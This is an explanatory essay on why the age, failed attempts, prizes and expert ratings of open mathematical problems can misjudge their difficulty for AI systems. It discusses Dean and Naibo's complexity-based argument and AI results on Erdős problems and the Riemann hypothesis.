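# Why age, failed attempts and prizes can misjudge how hard an open problem is for machines

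## How the difficulty of an unsolved problem is guessed from the human record

An open problem in mathematics is a precise statement that nobody has yet resolved, meaning proved or disproved. Until someone resolves it, its difficulty is unknown. A proof might need a new theory and three hundred pages, or only a short trick that everyone overlooked, and the two cases look the same beforehand. People therefore guess the difficulty from observable facts that stand in for it, called *difficulty proxies*. The usual ones are the problem's age (how long it has been open), its attempt history (who has worked on it), its prize (how much money is offered for a solution) and its expert rating (what specialists think of it). Together these make up the problem's *human record*.

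For a long time, mainly mathematicians used estimates of how hard an unsolved problem is, mostly to decide what to work on or what to give a student. People who measure AI systems now need these estimates too.

### Open problems as test tasks

AI models are usually tested on questions whose answers are already known, but they have quickly outgrown these tests. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, for which specialists wrote the hardest questions they could think of. The best score rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release. *UQ* instead uses 500 questions from the Stack Exchange network of question-and-answer sites that nobody there had answered. The research organisation Epoch AI has done something similar for mathematics with two collections of open problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős. According to the website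 *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, Paul Erdős (1913–1996), the Hungarian mathematician whose problems make up the second collection, already believed that a well-chosen problem isolates an essential difficulty and so serves as a benchmark for its field.

A benchmark of this sort depends on an estimate of how hard its problems are, and that estimate can be too high or too low. In January 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems on the list of Erdős's questions. Mathematicians generally regarded these problems as relatively easy, as Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, and one of them turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Anyone who assumed that an Erdős problem open for decades must be beyond the best human experts would have wrongly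 concluded that the model had surpassed them.

A model's failure can also give false reassurance. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, as mathematicians believe, no counterexample exists, and the evaluator learns nothing about the model from its failure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the announcement of its first collection, rules out such tasks for this reason. A set of solvable but far too hard problems has a milder form of this defect, because models can improve a good deal and still score zero.

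### Age and attempts

A problem's age is the number of years since someone first stated it. Age seems informative because somebody could have solved the problem in any of those years and nobody did. It is also easy to look up, which may be why so many people who select problems use it. Nie and colleagues kept only questions at least two years old, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* requires that a problem in its lowest tier be at least ten years old and that two independent teams have worked on it.

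Forecasters have tried to turn age into a probability. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied the waiting times of 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 resolved and 84 open. The simplest curve that fitted was exponential, with a rate of 0.01 a year. At that rate, the share of conjectures still open after *t* years is e^(−0.01*t*), and the average wait is 100 years. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, reports a slower pace from a similar list, with a half-life of 117 years compared with the roughly 69 years implied by Hisano and Sornette's rate.

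Under an exponential curve, the chance that a problem is resolved in the coming year is about 1% whether it is five years old or three hundred, so age is no guide to how much work remains. Age is informative only if some conjectures are more likely to be resolved each year than others. Suppose half have a 5% chance each year and half have a 0.5% chance. After a century, fewer than one in a hundred of the easy ones are still open, against about 60% of the hard ones, so a century-old open problem is almost certainly one of the hard ones. People who find age impressive presumably have this second case in mind. Hisano and Sornette's data cannot decide between the two cases, because several other curves fitted about as well as the exponential, including some under which the yearly chance eventually falls with age.

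They acknowledged two other weaknesses, that the number of mathematicians has grown and that a conjecture proved within a few years seldom becomes famous enough for such a list. Their one concrete forecast shows how easily the method misleads. They gave a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check) by 2024. A rate of 0.01 a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem, but only about 11% over the twelve years remaining in 2012. They therefore seem to have counted decades that had already passed without a proof.

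Attempt history records who tried, for how long, by what methods and with what partial results. In principle it is much better evidence of difficulty than age, which shows nothing if the problem was neglected. Even five years of work by the right people may show a lot. Epoch AI asks the mathematicians who contribute problems how many people have made serious attempts. The answers range from 2–4 to 50–100, but they are recollections. Mathematicians publish proofs and partial results but rarely work that led nowhere. Nie and colleagues had no such informants, so they used a question's views and votes, which count readers rather than attempts.

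Even a problem recorded as open may already have been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, and at the end of October 2025 it listed 685 of 1,105 as open. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Bloom warns visitors not to assume that a problem listed as "unsolved" is unsolved.

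### What Erdős's prices measured

A prize expresses a problem's difficulty in money, and Erdős offered more prizes than anyone, putting sums from $25 into the thousands on hundreds of his own problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Cash for Math* (2017), his friend Ronald Graham recalled that Erdős would present a problem, say that he had thought about it for a while without seeing how to solve it, and then name a figure: "Maybe it's a $25 problem or possibly a $100 problem." The amount therefore began as one very strong solver's guess after a fairly short attempt, rather than a summary of other people's failures. The reward did sometimes grow with the difficulty, as Lee recounts in *The $25 problem*.

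The size of a prize Erdős offered is some evidence of a problem's difficulty, because he had wide experience of problems in his fields and had to pay when he was wrong. In 1974 he paid Endre Szemerédi $1,000 for solving a deep problem, and the work behind that solution later brought Szemerédi the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The $10,000 Erdős promised for a result on gaps between consecutive primes was a less reliable guide. He thought the sum a bit "rash" even as he offered it, according to Graham, who contributed half of it when five mathematicians collected.

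The prizes do not measure difficulty on a fixed scale, however. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the sums as reflecting how Erdős saw a problem's "importance and/or difficulty", so a $500 problem may be a hard one of moderate interest or a moderately hard one that he very much wanted solved. Bloom says the prizes are often a reasonable measure but not a consistent one. Where Erdős named different sums on different occasions, the website shows the highest, which biases the listed amounts upwards.

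Erdős offered a prize for the sunflower problem without knowing why it was hard. A sunflower is a family of sets in which every two sets have exactly the same elements in common, and the problem asks how many sets of a given size are needed before some of them must form a sunflower. Erdős offered $1,000 for the case of three-set sunflowers alone, and the website Erdős Problems quotes him as writing, "I really do not see why this question is so difficult". He knew it was hard because people, himself included, had failed to solve it. A prize set on that basis shows that others have failed, but not whether the same obstacle would stop a different kind of solver.

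Prizes still influence which problems are selected. A recorded cash offer is enough to get a problem onto Bloom's website, and many of the problems he chose for FrontierMath Erdős have large prizes, though he left out some other problems with large prizes.

### Expert ratings

An expert asked to rate a problem's difficulty can draw on the rest of the record and on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which methods look promising and why they stall. Epoch AI asked its contributors how long the mathematician best suited to a problem would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of solving it. Their guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The contributors stressed that their guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise". Epoch AI thinks that such a wide range still holds a little information, which seems fair for problems at the two ends but doubtful for those in the middle.

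Many ratings concern something other than difficulty. Epoch AI's four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", grade how much mathematicians would care about a solution. Other ratings do not come from experts. Nie and colleagues filtered their questions by having an AI model estimate how likely specialists were to solve each one, and the filter lowered the average estimate from 77.8% to 32.2%.

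The proxies are also not independent. A mathematician who rates a problem as very hard has usually heard how old it is, who failed to solve it and what prize Erdős offered for it. Agreement among all four proxies may therefore amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

### Difficulty for a machine

None of the four indicators measures how hard a problem is for a machine. To be testable, *machine difficulty* must be defined for a named system with a stated budget and stated tools, as either the cost of resolving the problem or the chance of doing so. The budget can change the result. Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, proved one of Erdős's conjectures in one of three attempts, at a cost of $363; that attempt would have failed under the $300 limit of their standard test. Tools can also change the result. In one of Liu's comparisons, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave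 a wrong proof of a statement about algebraic groups, while a program that ran GPT-5.5 in a loop of writing and checking found a correct one in 44 minutes. Liu helped build the program and chose the examples, so they show that such gaps occur but not how often. The definition also needs a date, because systems change within months. Of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all open in August 2026, 17 had solutions by 29 October.

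Solvers differ in overall power and also in *strength profile*, the pattern of what a solver does easily, does with great difficulty, or cannot do at all. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, can search enormous numbers of combinations, but it needs a finite formula to start from. A language model has been trained on more of the mathematical literature than any person could read. A model's profile need not match a human mathematician's. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers says that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

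Reports that "a computer solved" a problem also differ widely in how the work was divided between people and machines. In a *computer-assisted proof*, people devise the argument and the machine carries out a part too long to do by hand, as in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem. In an *automated proof*, people state the problem in a form that a program can process, and the program finds the derivation. William McCune's prover EQP did this in 1996 for the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. In an *autonomous AI proof*, the system finds its own approach and produces the whole argument without human guidance. In a study of 700 Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open ones this way.

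If a mathematician spent ten years reducing a problem to a calculation, a machine's success at the calculation does not show how hard the whole problem would be for it. Who chose the problem also matters. AutoMath, the program described in *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), searches for open problems and picks its own targets, so a list of its successes would be weak evidence of how it would fare on a problem that somebody else had picked.

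### How much should human failure count?

How much decades of human failure at a problem should lower a machine's estimated chance of solving it depends on how the machine's abilities relate to people's. Suppose mathematicians have solved 80 of 100 problems that were open fifty years ago, and a machine could solve 30 of the 100. If its successes are unrelated to theirs, it will solve about 6 of the remaining 20, so its chance stays at 30%. If it can solve only what people can also solve, and those 30 all lie among the 80, its chance on the remaining 20 drops to zero. If it is good at exactly what people are bad at, its chance on them rises above 30%. People disagree about how P(machine succeeds | humans failed) compares with P(machine succeeds), and there are three main answers.

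Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, hold that resolving open questions is inherently difficult for any computational system, for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. Another view is that the human record mostly shows where mathematicians directed their attention, so decades without a solution should lower the estimate of a machine's chance of success only to the extent that people worked on the problem. Others hold that difficulty depends on the solver, so how much past failures should lower that estimate depends on how closely the machine's strengths match those of the people who failed.

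## The view that problems long open to humans are hard for any solver

In their October 2025 paper in *Philosophia Mathematica*, Dean and Naibo argue mainly from theorems about what computers can decide, some of them ninety years old, and only secondarily from what AI systems have done so far. If they are right, better software will not remove the obstacle.

### The three premises

Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, set out the argument for mathematicians in roughly these steps:

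1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics. One can treat it as a *decision problem*, a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances: does this statement follow from these axioms? The computational complexity of that problem approximates the difficulty of finding proofs.
2. For a wide range of axioms, the problem has high complexity.
3. A problem of high complexity is inherently difficult to decide in general with any hardware that people can build and use.

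They conclude that advances in computing, including AI, will not radically change the inherent difficulty of settling significant open questions. This is a weaker claim than saying that machines will never prove an important theorem. They also expect computers to become routine tools for checking proofs and exploring conjectures.

Computational complexity is how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the input gets longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the easy example of testing whether two numbers share a divisor greater than 1. Euclid's algorithm does this in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the smaller number. For some other problems, every known method searches through a set of cases that grows at least exponentially with the length of the input.

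One objection to the first premise is that mathematicians write informal proofs, while the decision problem concerns formal ones, with every step derived from axioms. Dean and Naibo grant that formalising a proof can be laborious, but they think finding the idea is usually harder, so the measure is still informative.

### The theorems behind them

In the 1920s David Hilbert and his collaborators asked for a procedure that could determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given statement in a standard logical language follows from given axioms. G. H. Hardy thought it fortunate that nobody had one, because such a procedure would leave mathematicians with nothing to do.

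Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. No computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. For any program, one can write a statement that follows from suitable axioms exactly when the program stops. A procedure that could decide whether any statement follows from those axioms could therefore also decide which programs stop, which is impossible. The axioms can be strong enough to cover all of contemporary mathematics.

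A computer can still confirm that a statement is provable by generating every proof from the axioms, one after another, until it reaches a proof of that statement. If the statement has no proof, the search never ends, and nobody can tell from watching it whether a proof will eventually appear.

Even in a simple part of mathematics, there may be no procedure that decides every statement quickly. *Presburger arithmetic* is the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. It can express that every number is either even or one more than an even number, but it cannot express Goldbach's conjecture. Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that decides every statement in it. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such procedure must be very slow on some statements. For some constant *c* greater than zero, and for every sufficiently large *n*, there is a statement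 of length *n* on which the procedure needs more than 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps. If *c* were 0.1, a statement 50 symbols long could need 2^32 steps, about four billion, and one 100 symbols long could need 2^1024, a number with 309 digits.

Fischer and Rabin also showed that some true statements of Presburger arithmetic have only proofs that are at least doubly exponential in the statement's length, whichever usable set of axioms is chosen. This is the best support for the view that a problem can be hard for any solver, because a cleverer search does not help when the shortest proof is too long to write down. Rabin suspected that short statements with impractically long proofs are very common, perhaps almost the rule.

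Even for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" that SAT solvers handle, every known decision method takes exponential time in the worst case. Neural networks don't get around these results either. The processors that run them do a large but fixed number of calculations at once, and an ordinary computer can simulate such a processor with only a moderate slowdown. This argument would not apply to a machine that could add processors without limit, but such a machine appears to be physically impossible.

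### What failed attempts add

The theorems guarantee that hard statements exist, but they don't identify any famous conjecture as one of them. The record of human attempts might, because people tend to solve easier problems first. Problems that remain unsolved after many serious attempts more often need an idea that nobody has had or have very long proofs, which would be long for a machine too.

The strength of this informal argument depends on how different the attempts were. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be of a kind that a serious attempt has a 10% chance of solving or of a harder kind with a 1% chance. After twenty independent failures, the odds are almost 7 to 1 that it is the harder kind. If all twenty people tried the same approach and failed for the same reason, their failures are little more evidence than a single failure, and the odds are only about 1.1 to 1. If the harder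 kind is also harder for a machine, twenty independent failures lower the machine's estimated chance of success, while twenty failures of the same approach barely change it.

Some famous questions have stayed open for centuries. Dean and Naibo themselves take this as a reason not to dismiss the idea that a statement's logical form is a rough sign of how hard its proof is to find.

### Four observations about machine successes

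By 2025 computers had already resolved some open questions, and Dean and Naibo needed to explain why these successes did not count against them. They made four observations:

- The questions were not significant ones, judged by influential lists such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.
- This seems to reflect limits in principle on the methods and the hardware.
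- Most of the successes came from variants of *brute-force search*, in which a program generates candidates and tests them one after another.
- The statements had a simple logical form, called Σ1 (read "sigma one").

A Σ1 statement, such as "some odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors", asserts that a number with an easily checked property exists. If this example is true, a computer that tests 1, 3, 5 and so on will eventually find such a number. A Π1 ("pi one") statement asserts that every number has an easily checked property, as Goldbach's conjecture does for even numbers above 2. A computer can refute a false Π1 statement by finding one counterexample, but it cannot confirm a true one by testing cases, because there are infinitely many. Statements that alternate between "every" and "some", such as P ≠ NP, which has the form "for every number there is another such that ...",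 are more complex still.

One example is the Robbins problem, in which Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The mathematician Winker proved by hand that they are enough if one can derive from them that two elements *x* and *y* exist for which "*x* or *y*" equals *x*. McCune's program EQP then searched for the elements and the derivation. After several weeks of failed runs with other settings, a run that lasted eight days and used about 30 megabytes of memory found a derivation 13 lines long. In that run, EQP tried to rewrite terms 2,612,977 times, which yielded 49,548 equations.

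The claim that a derivation exists is a Σ1 statement. EQP chose what to try next using general settings, such as term length, rather than facts about Boolean algebras. Dean and Naibo give much the same description of the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which a SAT solver settled in 2016.

Dean and Naibo's third example is closer to current AI because it involves a language model. A *cap set* is a collection of points, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, that contains no three points in a line. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs that build such sets, kept the programs that scored best and prompted the model to improve them. After about 2.5 million rounds, it had raised the largest known cap set in eight dimensions from 496 points to 512. Dean and Naibo count this as brute force too, partly because the model's training on general computer code had nothing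 to do with cap sets. That seems a little harsh, since the rounds covered a minute fraction of the possible sets and, as they admit, nobody has explained why so small a search was enough.

### From infinitely many statements to one conjecture

The theorems describe infinite classes of statements, whereas mathematicians want to settle particular ones. A single conjecture has no complexity in the technical sense, because either a program that prints "true" or one that prints "false" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. A three-page proof of Goldbach's conjecture would not contradict the theorems of Church, Turing, Fischer or Rabin. The theorems also apply to human mathematicians, who have settled many hard questions without a general procedure.

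Dean and Naibo call this issue one of "considerable import" and compare it to testing whether a number is prime. Mathematicians have long had a special test for numbers of the form 2^*m* − 1 that is faster than the general methods. Similarly, the conjectures they choose to study might be easier or harder than the average statement. Rabin recognized in 1974 that a theory of difficulty was needed for the statements people care about, and Dean and Naibo know of no general attempt at one.

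Dean and Naibo reply that the successes up to 2025 were special cases of the sort a logician would have expected. They add that their argument might come to look obsolete if automation had enough successes to convince people that the questions they care about are within its reach. This reply is fair, but it weakens their argument considerably, because the theorems alone no longer support the conclusion about famous problems and the four observations must also hold for new cases.

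In a comment under the summary, a logician raised a different objection. He had long argued that AI will run into inherent complexity, but he did not see why this should stop it from finding proofs much faster than people do. He thought human mathematicians also search by trial and error at some level. An inherently difficult problem can still be much less difficult for a machine than for us, and only that comparison matters to someone estimating a machine's chance of solving it.

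### The cases by logical form

Logical form has to be read from a statement before anyone solves it. Once people have a proof, the statement is provably equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4, as Dean and Naibo point out, and its form no longer distinguishes it from anything else. On that basis the main machine-related cases look like this:

| Case | Logical form of the statement | Fits the Σ1 observation? |
|---|---|---|
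| Robbins problem | Σ1: a certain derivation exists | Yes |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | Σ1: a number with a checkable colouring property exists | Yes |
| Cap sets in eight dimensions | Finite: a suitable set of 512 points exists | Yes |
| R(B_8,B_10) = 37 | Finite: concerns colourings of networks with 36 and 37 points | Yes |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Finite: a suitable array of +1s and −1s exists | Yes |
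| Keller's conjecture in dimension 7 | Finite, after people reduced it to a search | Yes, after the reduction |
| Four-colour theorem | Π1, true: every finite map has a colouring with four colours | Only the part the computer checked |
| Jacobian conjecture | Π1, false: one counterexample refutes it | Yes |
| Unit distance conjecture | More complex than Π1, false: no single set of points refutes it | No |
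| Erdős–Sós conjecture | Π1, true: every graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | Π1, true: an inequality holds for every whole number | No |

A problem with finitely many candidate solutions can still be hard, as the search for Hadamard matrices shows. A Hadamard matrix is a square array of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Order 668 had been the smallest open case since 2005, and there are 2^446,224 ways to fill an array of that size, too many to try them all. According to Liu, three researchers assisted by Anthropic's model Claude announced a matrix of this order in August 2026.

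The four-colour theorem shows that computers can help prove a Π1 statement. People proved that the whole theorem follows from finitely many cases, and a computer checked those cases. Dean and Naibo credit the computer only with confirming a lemma in a human proof. That is reasonable, but it means that a finite computation can help settle a Π1 problem, as it can a Σ1 problem, when somebody finds the right reduction.

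Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. Georg Kreisel found an equivalent Π1 statement about whole numbers in the 1950s, and Jeffrey Lagarias later gave a simple one. In Lagarias's version, the hypothesis is true if and only if, for every positive whole number *n*, the divisors of *n* add up to at most *H* + *e*^*H* · ln *H*, where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. Anyone can check a particular *n*, but no number of such checks would prove the hypothesis.

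The classification works less well outside arithmetic. The Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow can break down, concerns functions rather than whole numbers. Dean and Naibo themselves ask whether logical form indicates how hard a problem is in such cases.

### The results of 2026

All three cases marked "No" date from 2026. The Jacobian counterexample has the expected form, but the conjecture was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century, one of the lists Dean and Naibo use to identify significant questions. The Erdős–Sós conjecture is harder to reconcile with their view because it is a true Π1 statement and AI produced a proof of it that was confirmed in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

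The disproof of the unit distance conjecture challenges almost everything Dean and Naibo observed. Erdős had conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) treats the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. OpenAI, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, describes the solution as autonomous. The claim of autonomy is the company's own, but nine mathematicians verified the argument. The proof applies algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane, and Dean and Naibo had listed borrowing methods from unrelated fields as characteristic of how people, rather than brute force, resolve old problems.

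The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case for this view to explain. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. A check in Lean does not establish that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, or that the proof makes no extra assumptions. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Lean's checker exists in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. In early December the Clay Institute had not yet decided whether to award its prize, according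 to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and no human yet fully understood the proof.

Defenders of the view could say that a proof too long for anyone to survey resembles brute force, which Dean and Naibo recognise partly by such length. But the search does not seem to have been blind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Dean and Naibo associate human proofs with this kind of reasoning by analogy from a solved case. The account is provisional, since Alpöge admits he is not yet expert in the parts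 that Claude worked out.

A better defence is that a human, Alpöge, chose the approach, so the proof does not show that Claude could have resolved the hypothesis alone. This gives less support to the original paper's thesis that applying AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs. When a mathematician succeeds with Claude where generations failed without it, that is at least some evidence that the difficulty has fallen.

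One could also defend the Σ1 observation by redescribing the result as "The Riemann hypothesis has a proof". This is a Σ1 statement, and Alpöge's Lean files are the object that makes it true. Dean and Naibo concede that, for this reason, a machine could in principle resolve a Millennium problem by searching for proofs. But the same redescription works for every theorem, so the observation would no longer predict which problems machines will solve.

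None of this affects the theorems, but the forecast has fared badly. Dean and Naibo wrote that if automated methods ever reached high-profile problems, that point "may still be a long way off". The unit distance result came seven months after the paper appeared in print. They had promised a sequel on newer developments, but they do not appear to have answered the 2026 results in print. They published a précis of their position, *On open questions, artificial intelligence, and mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2025), in August 2025, before any of those results.

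Their weaker claim, that open questions remain difficult in general, has more support. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release and that OpenAI withdrew three within days. Even if every manuscript were correct and settled a different problem, the model would have left more than 80% of the problems unsolved.

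The informal argument from failed attempts also survives in part. Generations of leading mathematicians tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* recounts, and that record was about as discouraging as a problem can have. One success does not make such a record worthless as evidence, especially when people noticed the case because it succeeded. But the record may have reflected less work than it seemed to, because many experts saw no clear path to a solution and spent little time working on the hypothesis directly.

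## The view that the human record mostly shows where attention went

Mathematicians have time for only a few serious projects a year, and they choose ones that seem feasible and that colleagues will care about. An expert who sees no way to approach a famous problem usually works on something else, as many did with the Riemann hypothesis. Obscure problems may not even be considered. People who hold this view think these choices explain much of the human record. A question can stay open for sixty years because it is hard or because nobody tried seriously to solve it.

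If nobody has worked on an old open problem, an AI model's chance of solving it should be about the same as its chance of solving a similar problem posed last week.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős's problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his warnings there that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. If an AI model solves a problem that has been open for 50 years, it is more likely that nobody had really tried to solve it than that it had "resisted all human efforts" for that long.

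Bloom had a similar thought before AI models could prove anything of interest. When he started his website in 2023, he wondered whether modern techniques, many unknown to Erdős, could "clear up many of these more obscure problems", as Quanta Magazine quotes him. That would leave a core of interesting and difficult ones.

### What "open" meant in 2025

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke explain that the label "open" on Bloom's website meant, in practice, roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and had not found one. A problem could have this label even if nobody had tried to solve it.

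Such searches often failed because Erdős's problems were scattered across more than 1,500 papers, and the solutions were scattered just as widely. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem #490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found a solution in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

The ten forgotten solutions that he and Sellke found with GPT-5 had escaped notice for similar reasons. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney began with #339 because it looked too approachable to still be open. About 700 later works cite the 100-page paper in which Erdős and Graham posed it, and one of them contained the solution. The solution to #515 follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.

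Problem #1043, a question about polynomials, shows how far this can distort a problem's age. Erdős and two co-authors posed it in 1958, and Christian Pommerenke settled it in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, relying on an earlier paper of his in German. The problem had been open for three years, but anyone who trusted its "open" label in 2025 would have counted 67 years of failure.

Even the number of open problems depends on how problems are labelled. Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the website's database has several statuses between open and solved, such as "falsifiable" and "independent", and that the site displays only some of them as open.

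After the GPT-5 searches, Bloom, Tao and others began reporting unsuccessful literature searches on the website. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. By 2026 the label "open" therefore meant somewhat more than it had a year earlier, at least for problems with such a report.

### What AI found by working through the list

The largest early search was Google DeepMind's. In the first days of December 2025, its agent Aletheia attempted all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and passed on 212 that it rated as possibly correct, and mathematicians graded those. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report results that divide up as follows:

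| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer that passed the agent's own check | 488 |
| Answer too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Wrong answer | 137 |
| Correct answer to something other than the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct answer, but a solution was already in print | 8 |
| New solution to all or part of the problem | 5 |

Wording explains most of the 50 answers in the fourth row. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions, so it often took a technical term in a valid but unintended sense, which sometimes made the question trivial. In other cases the question was worded incorrectly. Aletheia solved #75 as the website stated it, which took real work. The website had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated his question there.

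Checking the proof in Lean would not have caught the misstatement. Such a check also cannot show whether a result is new, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*.

Feng and colleagues spent longer searching for earlier solutions than checking the mathematics, and the search kept reducing their count of new solutions, from nine at one stage to five at publication. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so one more had apparently turned out to be known. The answer to #1089 was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős.

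Problem #397 is the clearest example of an old problem that was never hard. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's proof-writing program Aristotle, separately found one too. The problem matched a question from the 2012 Chinese selection test, so for years a list of open research problems included one that examiners had expected strong school pupils to solve.

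Problem #728, a question about when certain numbers divide others, was truly open. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had already mistaken a solved problem for an open one. On Christmas morning of 2025, Barreto announced that an AI model had solved #333, but within hours another user found that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. On 4 January 2026, the pair obtained a proof of #728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Aristotle translated it into Lean and repaired some small errors, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Tao accepted that the model had solved the problem "more or less autonomously".

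Even so, #728 seems to have been easy. Liu describes it as a minor problem that was solved with known methods, and Barreto himself, a co-author of Feng's paper, stresses that the proof closely follows earlier arguments by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they wrote prompts that made the problems sound easier than they were. This is only two users' impression, but if it is right, labeling a problem "open" can make a model less likely to solve it, even when the model could easily do so, much as the label discourages people.

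In a post that January, Tao wrote that in the cases so far, the more of the work AI had done, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. The cases ranged from short proofs that AI had found alone, mostly by a standard technique, to difficult research papers that people had written by mostly traditional means, with AI helping on code, references or pictures. He attributed the pattern partly to selection, because it takes few resources to run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems and collect the few that turn out to be simple.

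By February 2026, according to Scientific American, Tao's wiki credited AI tools with helping to move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October. They fell into three groups:

- Most were the result of literature searches.
- In many others, models combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, often in conversation with a mathematician.
- In at least two, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

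At the end of January, Feng and colleagues gave a more generous count, crediting AI with autonomously solving eight problems in full and three in part. By Barreto's account, four of the eight solutions closely follow earlier human arguments, which may explain most of the difference.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had been open "through obscurity rather than difficulty", and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. Hindsight may bias this judgement, because many proofs look easy once written down. The forgotten solutions are firmer evidence of obscurity. When a mathematician settled a question in a passing remark and nobody noticed for decades, clearly nobody had been working on it steadily.

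The searches provide much less evidence about the rest of the list. Aletheia correctly answered the intended problem in 13 of 700 cases, fewer than 2%. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars each. Tao estimated in January that 1–2% of the open problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. The other 98% could be hard, or they could be neglected problems of moderate difficulty that were still beyond those systems.

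### Effort, not years

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why effort, rather than age, is evidence of a problem's difficulty. Let *E* be the expert-years of serious work that people have put into a problem, and let *h* be the success rate per expert-year. If the rate is constant and the attempts are independent, the chance that the problem is still open after effort *E* is exp(−*hE*). If *h* is 0.1, for example, the chance that the problem is still open after ten expert-years is exp(−1), or about 37%.

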